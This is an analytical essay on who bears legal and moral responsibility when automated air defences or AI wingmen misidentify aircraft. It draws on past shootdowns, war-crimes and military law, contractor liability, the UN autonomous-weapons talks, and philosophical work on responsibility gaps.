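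An autonomous wingman will make it harder to separate fact from analysis. A log of sensor data is factual, but if safety investigators ask the contractor's engineers why the software labelled a friendly jet hostile, the answer may be confidential. Under Air Force rules, an animation made only from recorder data is unprotected, while one that includes the investigators' analysis is privileged. It is unclear how the Air Force would treat a rerun of the software on the recorded data.

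An accused pilot might need that rerun to show that the wingman had presented convincing but false evidence. The accident board could do its own rerun if someone had preserved the software version used on the flight. Because companies may change the software overnight, preserving that version should be one of the first steps after any shootdown.

### The duty to check the target

Which legal rules apply depends heavily on who was hit. The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, such as prisoners and the wounded. It has few rules about forces that attack their own side by mistake. Shooting down a friendly fighter is therefore normally a matter for military discipline and national criminal law, while shooting down an airliner may also be a war crime.

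Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main precautions for protecting civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States, Iran and Turkey have not ratified the protocol, but some of its rules bind them as customary law. Britain, Australia and Germany have ratified it.

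"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A missile-defence crew with a minute to decide must therefore check more than one with 10 seconds, and neither has to make checks that its equipment does not allow.

The duty also covers people who had much more time. A commander who put the battery in automatic mode counts as having planned the attack, and may have had days to find out which airliners used the area. A pilot who authorises a wingman to attack any enemy fighter in a block of sky has the same duty, and must first check, as far as possible, that no civilian aircraft is due to fly through it.

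The duty to cancel an attack is meaningful only if someone can see that the target is wrong and still stop the weapon. A Patriot crew can abort a missile after launch. If a pilot cannot, the pilot is not at fault for failing to do so, but the officials who approved the design should have considered this limitation in the legal review.

Failing to take a feasible precaution breaches the law of war, and the state is responsible for the breach. The failure alone is not a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. To convict a person, a prosecutor has to prove that person's state of mind.

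### Intent, mistakes and orders

Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They must have meant to do the act, and must either have meant to cause its consequences or have known that these would follow in the ordinary course of events. They must also have known the relevant circumstances, such as that the people they were attacking were civilians. The United States, Iran, Israel, Russia and Turkey are not members of the International Criminal Court, but the article is a convenient summary of what a war-crimes prosecution usually requires.

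Suppose a crew sees a track labelled "ballistic missile", fires, and destroys an airliner. The crew meant to fire but did not know that the target was civilian. Article 32 allows a mistake of fact as a defence if it means that the person lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. It does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a crew that was careless but honest has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Carelessness may still count against the crew, because a court might not believe that the crew really thought it was shooting at a missile if the screen also showed a civilian transponder code.

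An operator has a stronger defence when the machine's mistake is more convincing. Operators whom the system misled will seldom be liable under war-crimes law, which does not apply to ordinary friendly fire.

American military law sets a much lower bar for dereliction of duty, an offence under article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it through wilfulness, neglect or culpable inefficiency, but not that the accused meant to harm anyone. If people died, prosecutors can add charges of negligent homicide or involuntary manslaughter.

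A mistake is a weaker defence to these charges. If the offence is based on negligence, the mistake must have been reasonable as well as honest. But someone who made a real effort and lacked the ability to do better is not guilty of dereliction. This could protect a poorly trained crew, and the Army's own board judged that the Patriot crews of 2003 were poorly trained.

The case of the battalion tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003 shows how the test might work. In *White v. Raytheon Company*, the later lawsuit over the pilot's death, Judge Stearns (2008) summarised the errors that Raytheon, the manufacturer, attributed to the Army. Relying partly on a letter from the commander of US naval forces in the region, Raytheon argued that the director had failed to "amplify" the radar data (call up more detail about the target), although special instructions for the campaign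 required it. It also argued that the director and others at the command post had not confirmed the target's identity or noticed that it was taking evasive action. They could have ordered the missile to destroy itself at any point up to interception.

If those special instructions applied, they gave the director a definite duty, which makes dereliction easier to prove than general poor judgement. They also give some support to the Army board's criticism, which Hawley dismissed as hindsight. But Raytheon had an interest in blaming the operators, and no court tested its claims. The point about evasive action is also hard to reconcile with Hawley's later account of a false radar track, unless the real aircraft appeared on the screen after the launch. A prosecutor would still have to show that the director had time to call up the data. There is no public record of a court-martial.

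Obedience to orders protects subordinates well in cases like this. Under American military law it is a defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Article 33 of the Rome Statute provides a similar but somewhat narrower defence, which applies only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to fire at a track marked hostile would not normally look unlawful to the person at the console, but an order to fire at what everyone in the room had recognised as an airliner would.

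A pilot who approves an AI wingman's proposal cannot claim to have been following its orders, because software has no rank. The pilot can only claim to have been mistaken. However, if a commander ordered pilots to attack every track with a confidence score above 80%, a stricter version of the rule in Scielzo and Lin's experiment, a pilot who did so could claim to have been following orders. Investigators would then have to ask the commander why 80% was enough.

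### Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known about it but failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution. The "should have known" standard is stricter on commanders than article 30 because it can cover negligence.

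Command responsibility requires that somebody below the commander committed a crime. An AI wingman cannot commit one because it cannot intend or know anything in the legal sense. If the pilot supervising it made an honest mistake, the pilot did not commit a crime either, so there is none for which the commander can be held responsible. The duty to punish subordinates also makes little sense when the subordinate is a machine. A commander can ground the wingman, report the fault and demand a correction, but these are ordinary safety measures rather than punishment.

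Commanders may be guilty of a war crime if they should have known that their soldiers were about to shoot down an airliner on purpose. Command responsibility does not apply to a commander who should have known that software was about to shoot one down by mistake, even though the negligence and the loss of life are the same.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly for using the weapon, but would then have to meet the ordinary test of intent and knowledge. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read "will occur in the ordinary course of events" to mean something close to certainty. Suppose a commander leaves a battery in automatic mode, knowing that it mistakes 0.1% of civilian aircraft for missiles and that nobody will have time to stop it. The chance of at least one wrongful attack depends on the traffic:

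100 civilian aircraft: 1 − 0.999^100 = about 10%

5,000 civilian aircraft: 1 − 0.999^5,000 = about 99%

With 100 aircraft, the commander knew about a risk, which is probably not enough for a conviction. An attack on a civilian aircraft was almost certain with 5,000, and the commander knew it. Courts might still disagree about which crime that was, because the commander was trying to stop missiles. Measured error rates matter legally as well as technically, because a commander who has never seen any can more easily deny knowing what would happen. Some national courts and earlier war-crimes tribunals have accepted recklessness for certain crimes, which would make the case with 100 aircraft easier to prosecute.

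The doctrine of command responsibility seldom applies to friendly fire, even when every subordinate is human, because there is usually no war crime. The commander may still be guilty of dereliction of duty, for example for failing to tell the batteries about a corridor for returning aircraft. That charge concerns the commander's own conduct, so it can apply whether the subordinate is a person or a program.

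### Who was punished in earlier cases

None of these five cases involved machine learning, but all of them involved people who acted on a wrong identification.

| Case | Killed | Consequences for individuals | Who was protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 civilians | None for the ship's captain | The US government and the makers of Aegis, from lawsuits |
| Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994 | 26 people, mostly American and allied personnel | One captain tried and acquitted; several officers barred from flying duties | The lead pilot, who testified under immunity |
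| Tarnak Farm, 2002 | Four Canadian soldiers | Two majors reprimanded, one of them also fined | Nobody by formal immunity |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | One US Navy pilot | A reprimand recommended | Raytheon, after the government withheld secret evidence |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 176 civilians | Ten people sentenced to prison | Iran, to a large extent, in foreign courts |

In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The pilots had queried the helicopters' IFF and flown past to look at them, but mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. The crew of a radar aircraft had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly but did not stop the attack. The Air Force charged the second pilot, a lieutenant colonel, with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but dropped the charges after a pretrial hearing. It also charged several officers involved in controlling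 the airspace. Only one of them, a captain who supervised controllers on the radar aircraft, went before a court-martial, and he was acquitted in 1995.

Many relatives were angry that nobody had been convicted. The Air Force's chief of staff then reviewed the officers' records and barred several of them, including both F-15 pilots, from flying duties for three years. The pilots, the controllers and the officers who had let helicopters and fighters operate under different procedures shared responsibility, which made it hard to prove a crime by any one of them. The same would be true if a wingman had several controllers in one flight.

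One night in April 2002, an American F-16 pilot saw gunfire at Tarnak Farm in Afghanistan, which turned out to come from a Canadian training exercise. He asked for permission to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to stand by and then to hold fire. The pilot declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a guided bomb, which killed four soldiers and wounded eight. The Air Force charged him and his flight lead with involuntary manslaughter, assault and dereliction, but later dropped the manslaughter and assault charges. In 2004 a general found the pilot guilty of dereliction in a disciplinary proceeding, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. The flight lead received a reprimand and retired.

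The pilot's defence was that he honestly feared someone was shooting at his formation. The general did not accept that this justified dropping the bomb, largely because the pilot had not waited for the controller and could have flown away. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming at it has a stronger claim to self-defence because it cannot move out of the way.

Iran's case is the only one of the five that ended in prison sentences. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, one of its air-defence units shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. Iran's investigators said that the crew had not realigned its radar correctly after moving the launcher, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. In 2023 a military court sentenced the unit's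 commander to a term that press reports put at 10 or 13 years, and nine others to between one and three years.

Relatives of the victims called the trial a sham and objected that no senior official had faced charges. The official account resembles the loss of the Tornado in 2003. In both cases, the aircraft was misidentified and the crew was cut off from people with better information. One important difference is that the Patriot crew had acted within its rules of engagement, while the Iranian operator, by this account, had not.

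Courts have also disagreed about whether the Iranians made a mistake. In 2021 an Ontario judge concluded that the attack was probably intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case and the judge applied the civil standard of proof, so the finding would not have been enough for a criminal conviction. A month later, the Canadian government's own forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that the attack was premeditated.

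In both cases where the person who fired was punished, that person had reportedly ignored an order to wait or acted without a required permission. Such a breach is much easier to prove than a bad judgement about a radar track. A pilot who approves a wingman's wrong proposal within the rules will usually have committed no such breach, so these cases will be hard to prosecute. Rank also seems to matter, since no general or admiral faced a criminal trial over any of the five shootdowns, although senior officers had set the procedures, approved the weapons or decided whether civilian aircraft could keep flying.

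### Claims against the state

States can owe compensation even if nobody committed a crime. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and many of its obligations do not depend on anyone's intent. The harder problem for a victim's family is finding a court that can hear the claim, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries. The Ontario judge could hear the claim against Iran only because Canadian law makes an exception for terrorism, so the families had a strong reason to argue that the attack was deliberate.

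Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, rejected the government's argument that judges should not examine military decisions at all, noting that courts had long heard claims for damages over military operations. The families still lost because Congress has allowed people to sue the government for negligence, but not over the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war".

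The court held that the exception applied even though Congress had not declared war on Iran in 1988, because the US Navy was deliberately fighting Iranian forces on a significant scale. It added that the exception also covers attacks on the wrong target, even if the military was careless. A victim's family could therefore lose even if it proved that the crew of the USS Vincennes had misread a correct Aegis display.

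The court reasoned that the threat of lawsuits is meant to make people more careful, and that Congress did not want troops to worry about damages in combat. The exception protects the government from lawsuits over mistakes made by the sailor at the console and by the people who designed the display or wrote the procedures years before. The court's argument is fair for the sailor but less convincing for the others, who were not in combat and had time to be careful.

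In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice without admitting legal liability. The settlement included $61.8 million for the victims' families. The United States did not punish the captain of the Vincennes, who later received a medal for his service, and senior officials rejected a proposal to censure one of his officers.

American service members are in an even weaker position than foreign civilians. *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, bars them and their families from suing the government for injuries connected with their service. The relatives of the Americans in the Black Hawks therefore could not sue, however negligent the Air Force had been. Because of this barrier, the family of Lieutenant Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by the Patriot in 2003, sued the manufacturer, Raytheon. Their lawyer acknowledged that suing the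 government would be difficult, according to Fox News' *Widow of Navy pilot sues Raytheon over husband's death during Iraq invasion*.

### Claims against the manufacturer

Companies do not have the immunity that states have, but American courts have given weapons makers other protections. The main one comes from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A contractor escapes liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The Court reasoned that the government would otherwise pay for its own design choices through higher prices.

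If the Army already knew about Patriot's labelling errors, as Hawley reports, Raytheon had little to warn it about, and this strengthened the company's defence. The Army itself was immune. A pilot's family could therefore have nobody to sue over a fault that both the Army and the company knew about, but they would have a much better case if the company had hidden it.

No court seems to have decided how the test would apply to an AI wingman. The Air Force can approve a precise requirement, such as the share of friendly jets that the software must identify correctly. But a trained model has no written rules to approve, so a lawyer could argue that the government never approved the behaviour that caused the death. The company would answer that the government had approved the performance figures and the tests.

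The Ninth Circuit held in *Koohi* that the wartime exception also barred the claims against Aegis's manufacturers, although they were private companies. Anyone relying on that holding today would have to read it alongside *Hencely v. Fluor*, a later Supreme Court case about contractors in war zones.

The lawsuit by White's family got further than most. Raytheon first argued that the case was about the Army's decision to deploy Patriot, which judges could not question. Judge Stearns rejected this argument in December 2007, and the family asked to question three current or former Army officers who were said to have first-hand knowledge of the shootdown. But in September 2008 the Secretary of the Army claimed the state secrets privilege, under which the government can withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The claim covered Patriot's identification software and its weaknesses,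 the rules of engagement and the battery's orders.

Stearns accepted that the family could make out an initial case from public information. But Raytheon argued that it needed the secret material to defend itself by showing that the Army had accepted the limits of Patriot's target identification, and that the operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. After reading a classified statement from the Secretary, Stearns decided that a fair trial was impossible without the secrets and dismissed the case "for reasons of state".

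Besides the tactical director's errors, Raytheon listed others by the Army, including deploying the batteries in an untried configuration, leaving the airspace unrestricted and failing to connect Patriot to the rest of the air-defence system. A radar aircraft was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly at the time. Raytheon also raised the possibility that White had not switched on his IFF. Any of these might have been the decisive cause, but because the case was dismissed, no jury compared them with the alleged faults in Patriot.

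Courts have dismissed similar suits. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, Winter upheld the dismissal of a family's suit against the makers of missile defences that had failed to stop an attack on a US Navy frigate. Secrecy deprived the family of the evidence to make even an initial case. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the families of US Marines killed by an American Maverick missile tried to avoid arguments about design by claiming that this particular missile was badly made. As Stearns noted, the court dismissed that suit too, finding that even this claim would require examining secret decisions about when and how to use the missile.

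A lawsuit over a CCA would probably meet the same obstacle, because the Air Force already keeps most details of the wingmen's software and tactics secret. Secrecy hinders discipline less, since commanders and military courts can handle classified evidence. The likely result is that investigators with security clearances can examine an operator's actions, but outsiders can never examine the manufacturer's.

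### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed these problems in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle prevents a government from holding the software responsible, but it does not settle which human is responsible.

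The group of government experts that runs the talks later drafted more detailed rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would require states to "ensure individual accountability", operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. It would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires.

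The draft's provisions on friendly fire are much weaker. The duty to investigate would not normally apply, since friendly fire seldom breaks the law of war. For unintended engagements, the draft only recommends understandable displays, clear instructions and training that covers the weapon's limits. These measures are useful for operators, but the draft uses "should" for them and "must" for individual accountability. A government could therefore meet the mandatory requirements by punishing a crew member, while neglecting measures that might have prevented the mistake.

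A later version of the draft went further by requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) drew attention to this paragraph in August 2026. Traceability would help an investigator work out whether the mistake came from the software, the operator or the commander.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

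According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained hours before the adoption that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A wingman that could attack alone but normally waits for approval might therefore be a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN text, even if the American directive, which emphasises intended use, classed it as semi-autonomous. Both texts distinguish a particular formation of targets from a general class in much the same way.

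At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey has a strong interest in this interpretation because it already has an uncrewed fighter in service.

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. On 21 November they gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer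 robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed either positively or negatively.

The American government does not support a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the government argued in 2018 that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That may well be true of some weapons, but the accountability rules concern what follows a mistake, not how often mistakes happen.

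Countries that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the expert talks. The chair of the talks raised this possibility in March, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations. A separate treaty would avoid the veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

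## When it is fair to blame the operator

Whether an operator deserves blame is a separate question from whether a court or board punishes them. A court can acquit an operator who behaved badly if the prosecution cannot prove intent, and a board can reprimand an operator who did as well as anyone could have. Philosophers have debated the question of blame since 2004, often using imaginary machines that are more independent than any wingman or missile battery. Their arguments still help with the ordinary case in which a person approves, or fails to stop, an attack on the wrong aircraft.

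### Four conditions

Most accounts of blame start with whether the person had control. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. For an operator, control means being able to know the relevant facts and change the outcome, having enough time to do so, and having received fair preparation for the job.

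Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, gives a similar list for military teams of people and AI. To be blameworthy, people must have understood the situation, been able to intervene and decided freely. Someone with poor or partial information is not to blame, unless they kept themselves from being better informed. Devitt does not list time and preparation separately, but automation makes both a particular problem. A crew can have good data and a working abort button but too few seconds to use them, or plenty of time but no idea what a wrong label looks like.

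An operator is not excused if they caused one of the conditions to fail. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still to blame because they chose to drink before driving. The same is largely true of a pilot who skipped the briefing on the software's weaknesses and then believed a wrong label.

The same conditions apply to commanders and developers, who usually have far more time than the operator. Devitt's distinction between recklessness and negligence is useful for judging them. A reckless person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person does not consider that harm is likely.

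### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

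In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be held responsible. He argued that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, a machine that learns can do things they neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but did not choose its target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

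He compared them to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

Sparrow accepted that the weapons of his day were more like artillery, so his argument does not cover Patriot, which follows rules that engineers can read. But he also described a case much closer to that of a wingman's pilot, in which a computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe and the pilot fires because of an icon that is wrong. He asked whether the pilot could still be responsible but did not give a firm answer.

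Sparrow's argument is weaker when applied to misidentification. Nobody can predict which friendly jet the software will mislabel, but testers can measure how often it mislabels one. A commander who uses the software knowing that rate has accepted a risk, much like an artillery officer who knows that some shells fall short. Sparrow replied that this treats a "smart" weapon as merely an inaccurate one, although it chooses its own targets. That is a good reply in the case of a machine that kills prisoners for its own reasons, but it is less convincing for a wrong label, which is a kind of inaccuracy.

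Matthias's argument is stronger when the system's measured error rate no longer applies. If an enemy starts jamming the sensors, or a company replaces the software overnight, perhaps nobody knows how often the system is wrong. Even so, a commander who knew about the change could be at fault for continuing to use the system.

Later philosophers divided the gap into four, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains. In a culpability gap, no human deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain a decision to others. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public bodies. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The family of Nathan White, the pilot killed in 2003, faced a public accountability gap when secrecy ended their lawsuit, whether or not anybody deserved blame for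 his death.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that having a nominal human supervisor does not close any of these gaps. Requiring one may even encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people who take the blame for failures they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

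One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it.

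Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. At one point the stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet done so on that aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

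Elish also points out that, for certification, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. The same could happen with a wingman. If its specification required the tablet to display each proposal for eight seconds, and the tablet did so, an investigator could find that the software had met its requirements and record a wrong approval as pilot error.

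Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seemed able to intervene, which will often be true of a shootdown.

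Devitt similarly predicts that society will punish good soldiers whom the military has "cooked" by putting them in situations where they cannot decide well, while the people who build and deploy the systems face little accountability. Devitt distinguishes these soldiers from "bad apples", who commit crimes, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. In earlier shootdowns, however, armed forces sometimes protected their operators as well as their technology. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case, which Hawley thought undeserved, but there is no public record of punishment for the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the captain of the Vincennes kept his career.

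The concept of a crumple zone also does not establish how much blame the operator deserves. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish is right that early coverage gave too little attention to the company. But the driver also deserved some of the blame, because her main job was to watch the road and she could have done so.

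### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" was already popular in debates about autonomous weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what designers would have to do to keep people responsible, and proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

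The first, which they call "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. A system can fail this test and still get good results. A well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. An AI wingman that had learned to recognise enemy jets partly by the direction they came from might do equally well at first, but then mistake a friendly jet flying home from that direction for an enemy.

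The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If the programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the system, no one meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap. Hawley describes something close to it in the case of Patriot, where the Army's testers knew that labels could be wrong but the crews' training did not reflect this.

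Under the theory, pilots also have a duty to check, before they rely on a system, that it will let them do their job properly. A pilot who neglects this and later finds there is no way to avoid a collision may be to blame for the earlier neglect. But pilots have to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of these checks, so the blame can shift to those people. Designers must not make the checks unreasonably difficult.

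On this account, approving each attack does not ensure human control, because the person might be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. A commander may also have control without anyone approving each attack, if the commander understood the weapon and used it only where it could be trusted. Others insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, takes a middle position. He would prohibit weapons with no human on the loop but accept some that a person supervises, under restrictive conditions.

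Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how reliable a system must be, so their theory does not determine whether an error rate of 2% is acceptable. The tracing condition could also become a formality. A defence ministry might send one officer on a course and declare the system traceable to that officer, even though the officer has no power to change the rules of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably object, since they want somebody who can prevent harm as well as answer for it, but it is safer to require explicitly that the person can change the outcome.

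### Taking responsibility in advance

Some of Sparrow's critics propose a simpler solution. A sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does, even if they have no other causal link to the harm.

People can take on accountability and the duty to compensate by agreement, but not blame. If a general signs such an agreement after studying good test results and the wingman then shoots down a friendly jet, the general must answer for it and may decide to resign, but has not been careless. A general who signed without reading the results does deserve blame, and would deserve it even without the agreement.

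Making a person answerable for the weapon may help most before any accident, because that person then has a strong reason to ask about its error rate. This works only if they are free to refuse to sign for it. A junior officer pressured into signing would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Another reply is that the responsibility gap is not new. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, argues that much of the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas AI systems can record the information they considered and the options they rejected. The loss of the two Black Hawks in 1994 supports this reply, since people made every identification and no court convicted anyone.

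But the Black Hawk case is little reason to be relaxed about the gap. Software also makes the problem worse in one respect, because every wingman with the same software has the same fault, whereas a controller who misreads a screen makes one mistake. An audit trail could also make the pilot look more responsible than they were if it records every option the software rejected but only a button press from the human.

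Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think the benefits of autonomous systems can outweigh them. Kneer and Christen reply that the harms must then include the injustice of blaming the wrong people. Excusing operators too readily is also harmful. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear among military ethicists that a responsibility gap would weaken soldiers' moral self-restraint. A pilot who expects never to be blamed for an approval has less reason to check it.

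### One friendly aircraft, two versions

A hypothetical case shows how the four conditions work. A wingman flying well ahead of an F-22 detects a friendly fighter whose IFF has failed. The software labels the fighter "hostile" and proposes an attack. The F-22 pilot approves, and a missile kills the friendly pilot.

The developer's tests had shown that the software labels 2% of friendly aircraft as hostile when they give no IFF reply. The developer reported this to the Air Force, and the commander's staff had the report. The commander nevertheless allowed pilots to approve attacks based on the label alone, and nobody told the pilots about this error rate.

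In the first version, the wingman detects the fighter late, so the pilot has 8 seconds and sees only the label. In the second, the pilot has 60 seconds, and the unidentified aircraft is not yet threatening anyone. After 10 seconds, a controller in a radar aircraft radios that a friendly jet with a broken IFF is returning through the area.

| Condition | Pilot with 8 seconds | Pilot with 60 seconds and a warning | Commander | Developer |
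|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could know the facts | No | Yes, if the warning was audible and clear | Yes, from the test report | Yes, it measured the error rate |
| Could change the outcome | Yes, by refusing | Yes, by refusing or waiting | Yes, by requiring a second source | Partly, through the software and display |
| Had time | Not to check the label | Yes | Yes, days | Yes, months |
| Had fair preparation | No | Not for the software, but yes for radio warnings | Probably, with staff to explain the report | Yes |

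The pilot with 8 seconds deserves little or no blame. If flying and fighting take up 60% of the pilot's attention, the pilot has the equivalent of about three seconds to assess the proposal. If the rules had required a second source, a pilot who could not check should have refused, since refusing takes no longer than approving. But the commander had told pilots that the label was enough, and refusing could let an enemy aircraft attack a colleague.

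A pilot who has 60 seconds and a warning deserves serious blame. Even at 40% attention, the 50 seconds left after the call amount to about 20 seconds of undivided thought, enough to ask the controller where the friendly jet is. Poor training on the software is not much of an excuse, because any fighter pilot should know to take such a warning seriously. The pilot would be less to blame if another call drowned out the warning, or if the position it gave did not match the track. Investigators would have to find out what the pilot heard, as with the ceasefire calls to the Gettysburg.

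The commander acted the same way in both versions and is at fault in both. If 50 friendly aircraft without a working IFF cross the wingmen's path during the campaign, there is about a 64% chance that the software will label at least one of them hostile. If there are also 10 enemy aircraft and the software recognises nearly all of them, about one hostile label in ten will be wrong.

A commander who read the report and ignored the figure was reckless, and one who never asked for it was negligent. Either might still have been justified, for example if waiting for a second source would have led to more deaths. Devitt, drawing on Neta Crawford's work on civilian deaths, distinguishes accidents from harm that follows from an organisation's rules and procedures. By that distinction, the death may have been an accident for the pilot, who had 8 seconds, but not for the commander.

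The second pilot's mistake does not make the commander any less to blame. A disciplinary board that wants to close a case may nevertheless divide blame between them as if it were a fixed amount.

The developer fulfilled its most important duty by reporting the error rate. Sparrow would say that responsibility then passed to those who used the weapon anyway. But a display with only one label made it unnecessarily hard for the pilot to check, and the developer deserves some blame for that unless the Air Force had insisted on the design. If the developer had hidden the 2% error rate, it would deserve most of the blame and the commander much less. If an engineer had reported the figure and a manager had deleted it, the manager would be at fault rather than the engineer.

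There may also be nobody to blame, for example if everyone knew the error rate, the commander required a second source, and that source was wrong too. This would be a culpability gap, but Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in war. He objected to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. The Air Force would still owe the dead pilot's family an explanation.

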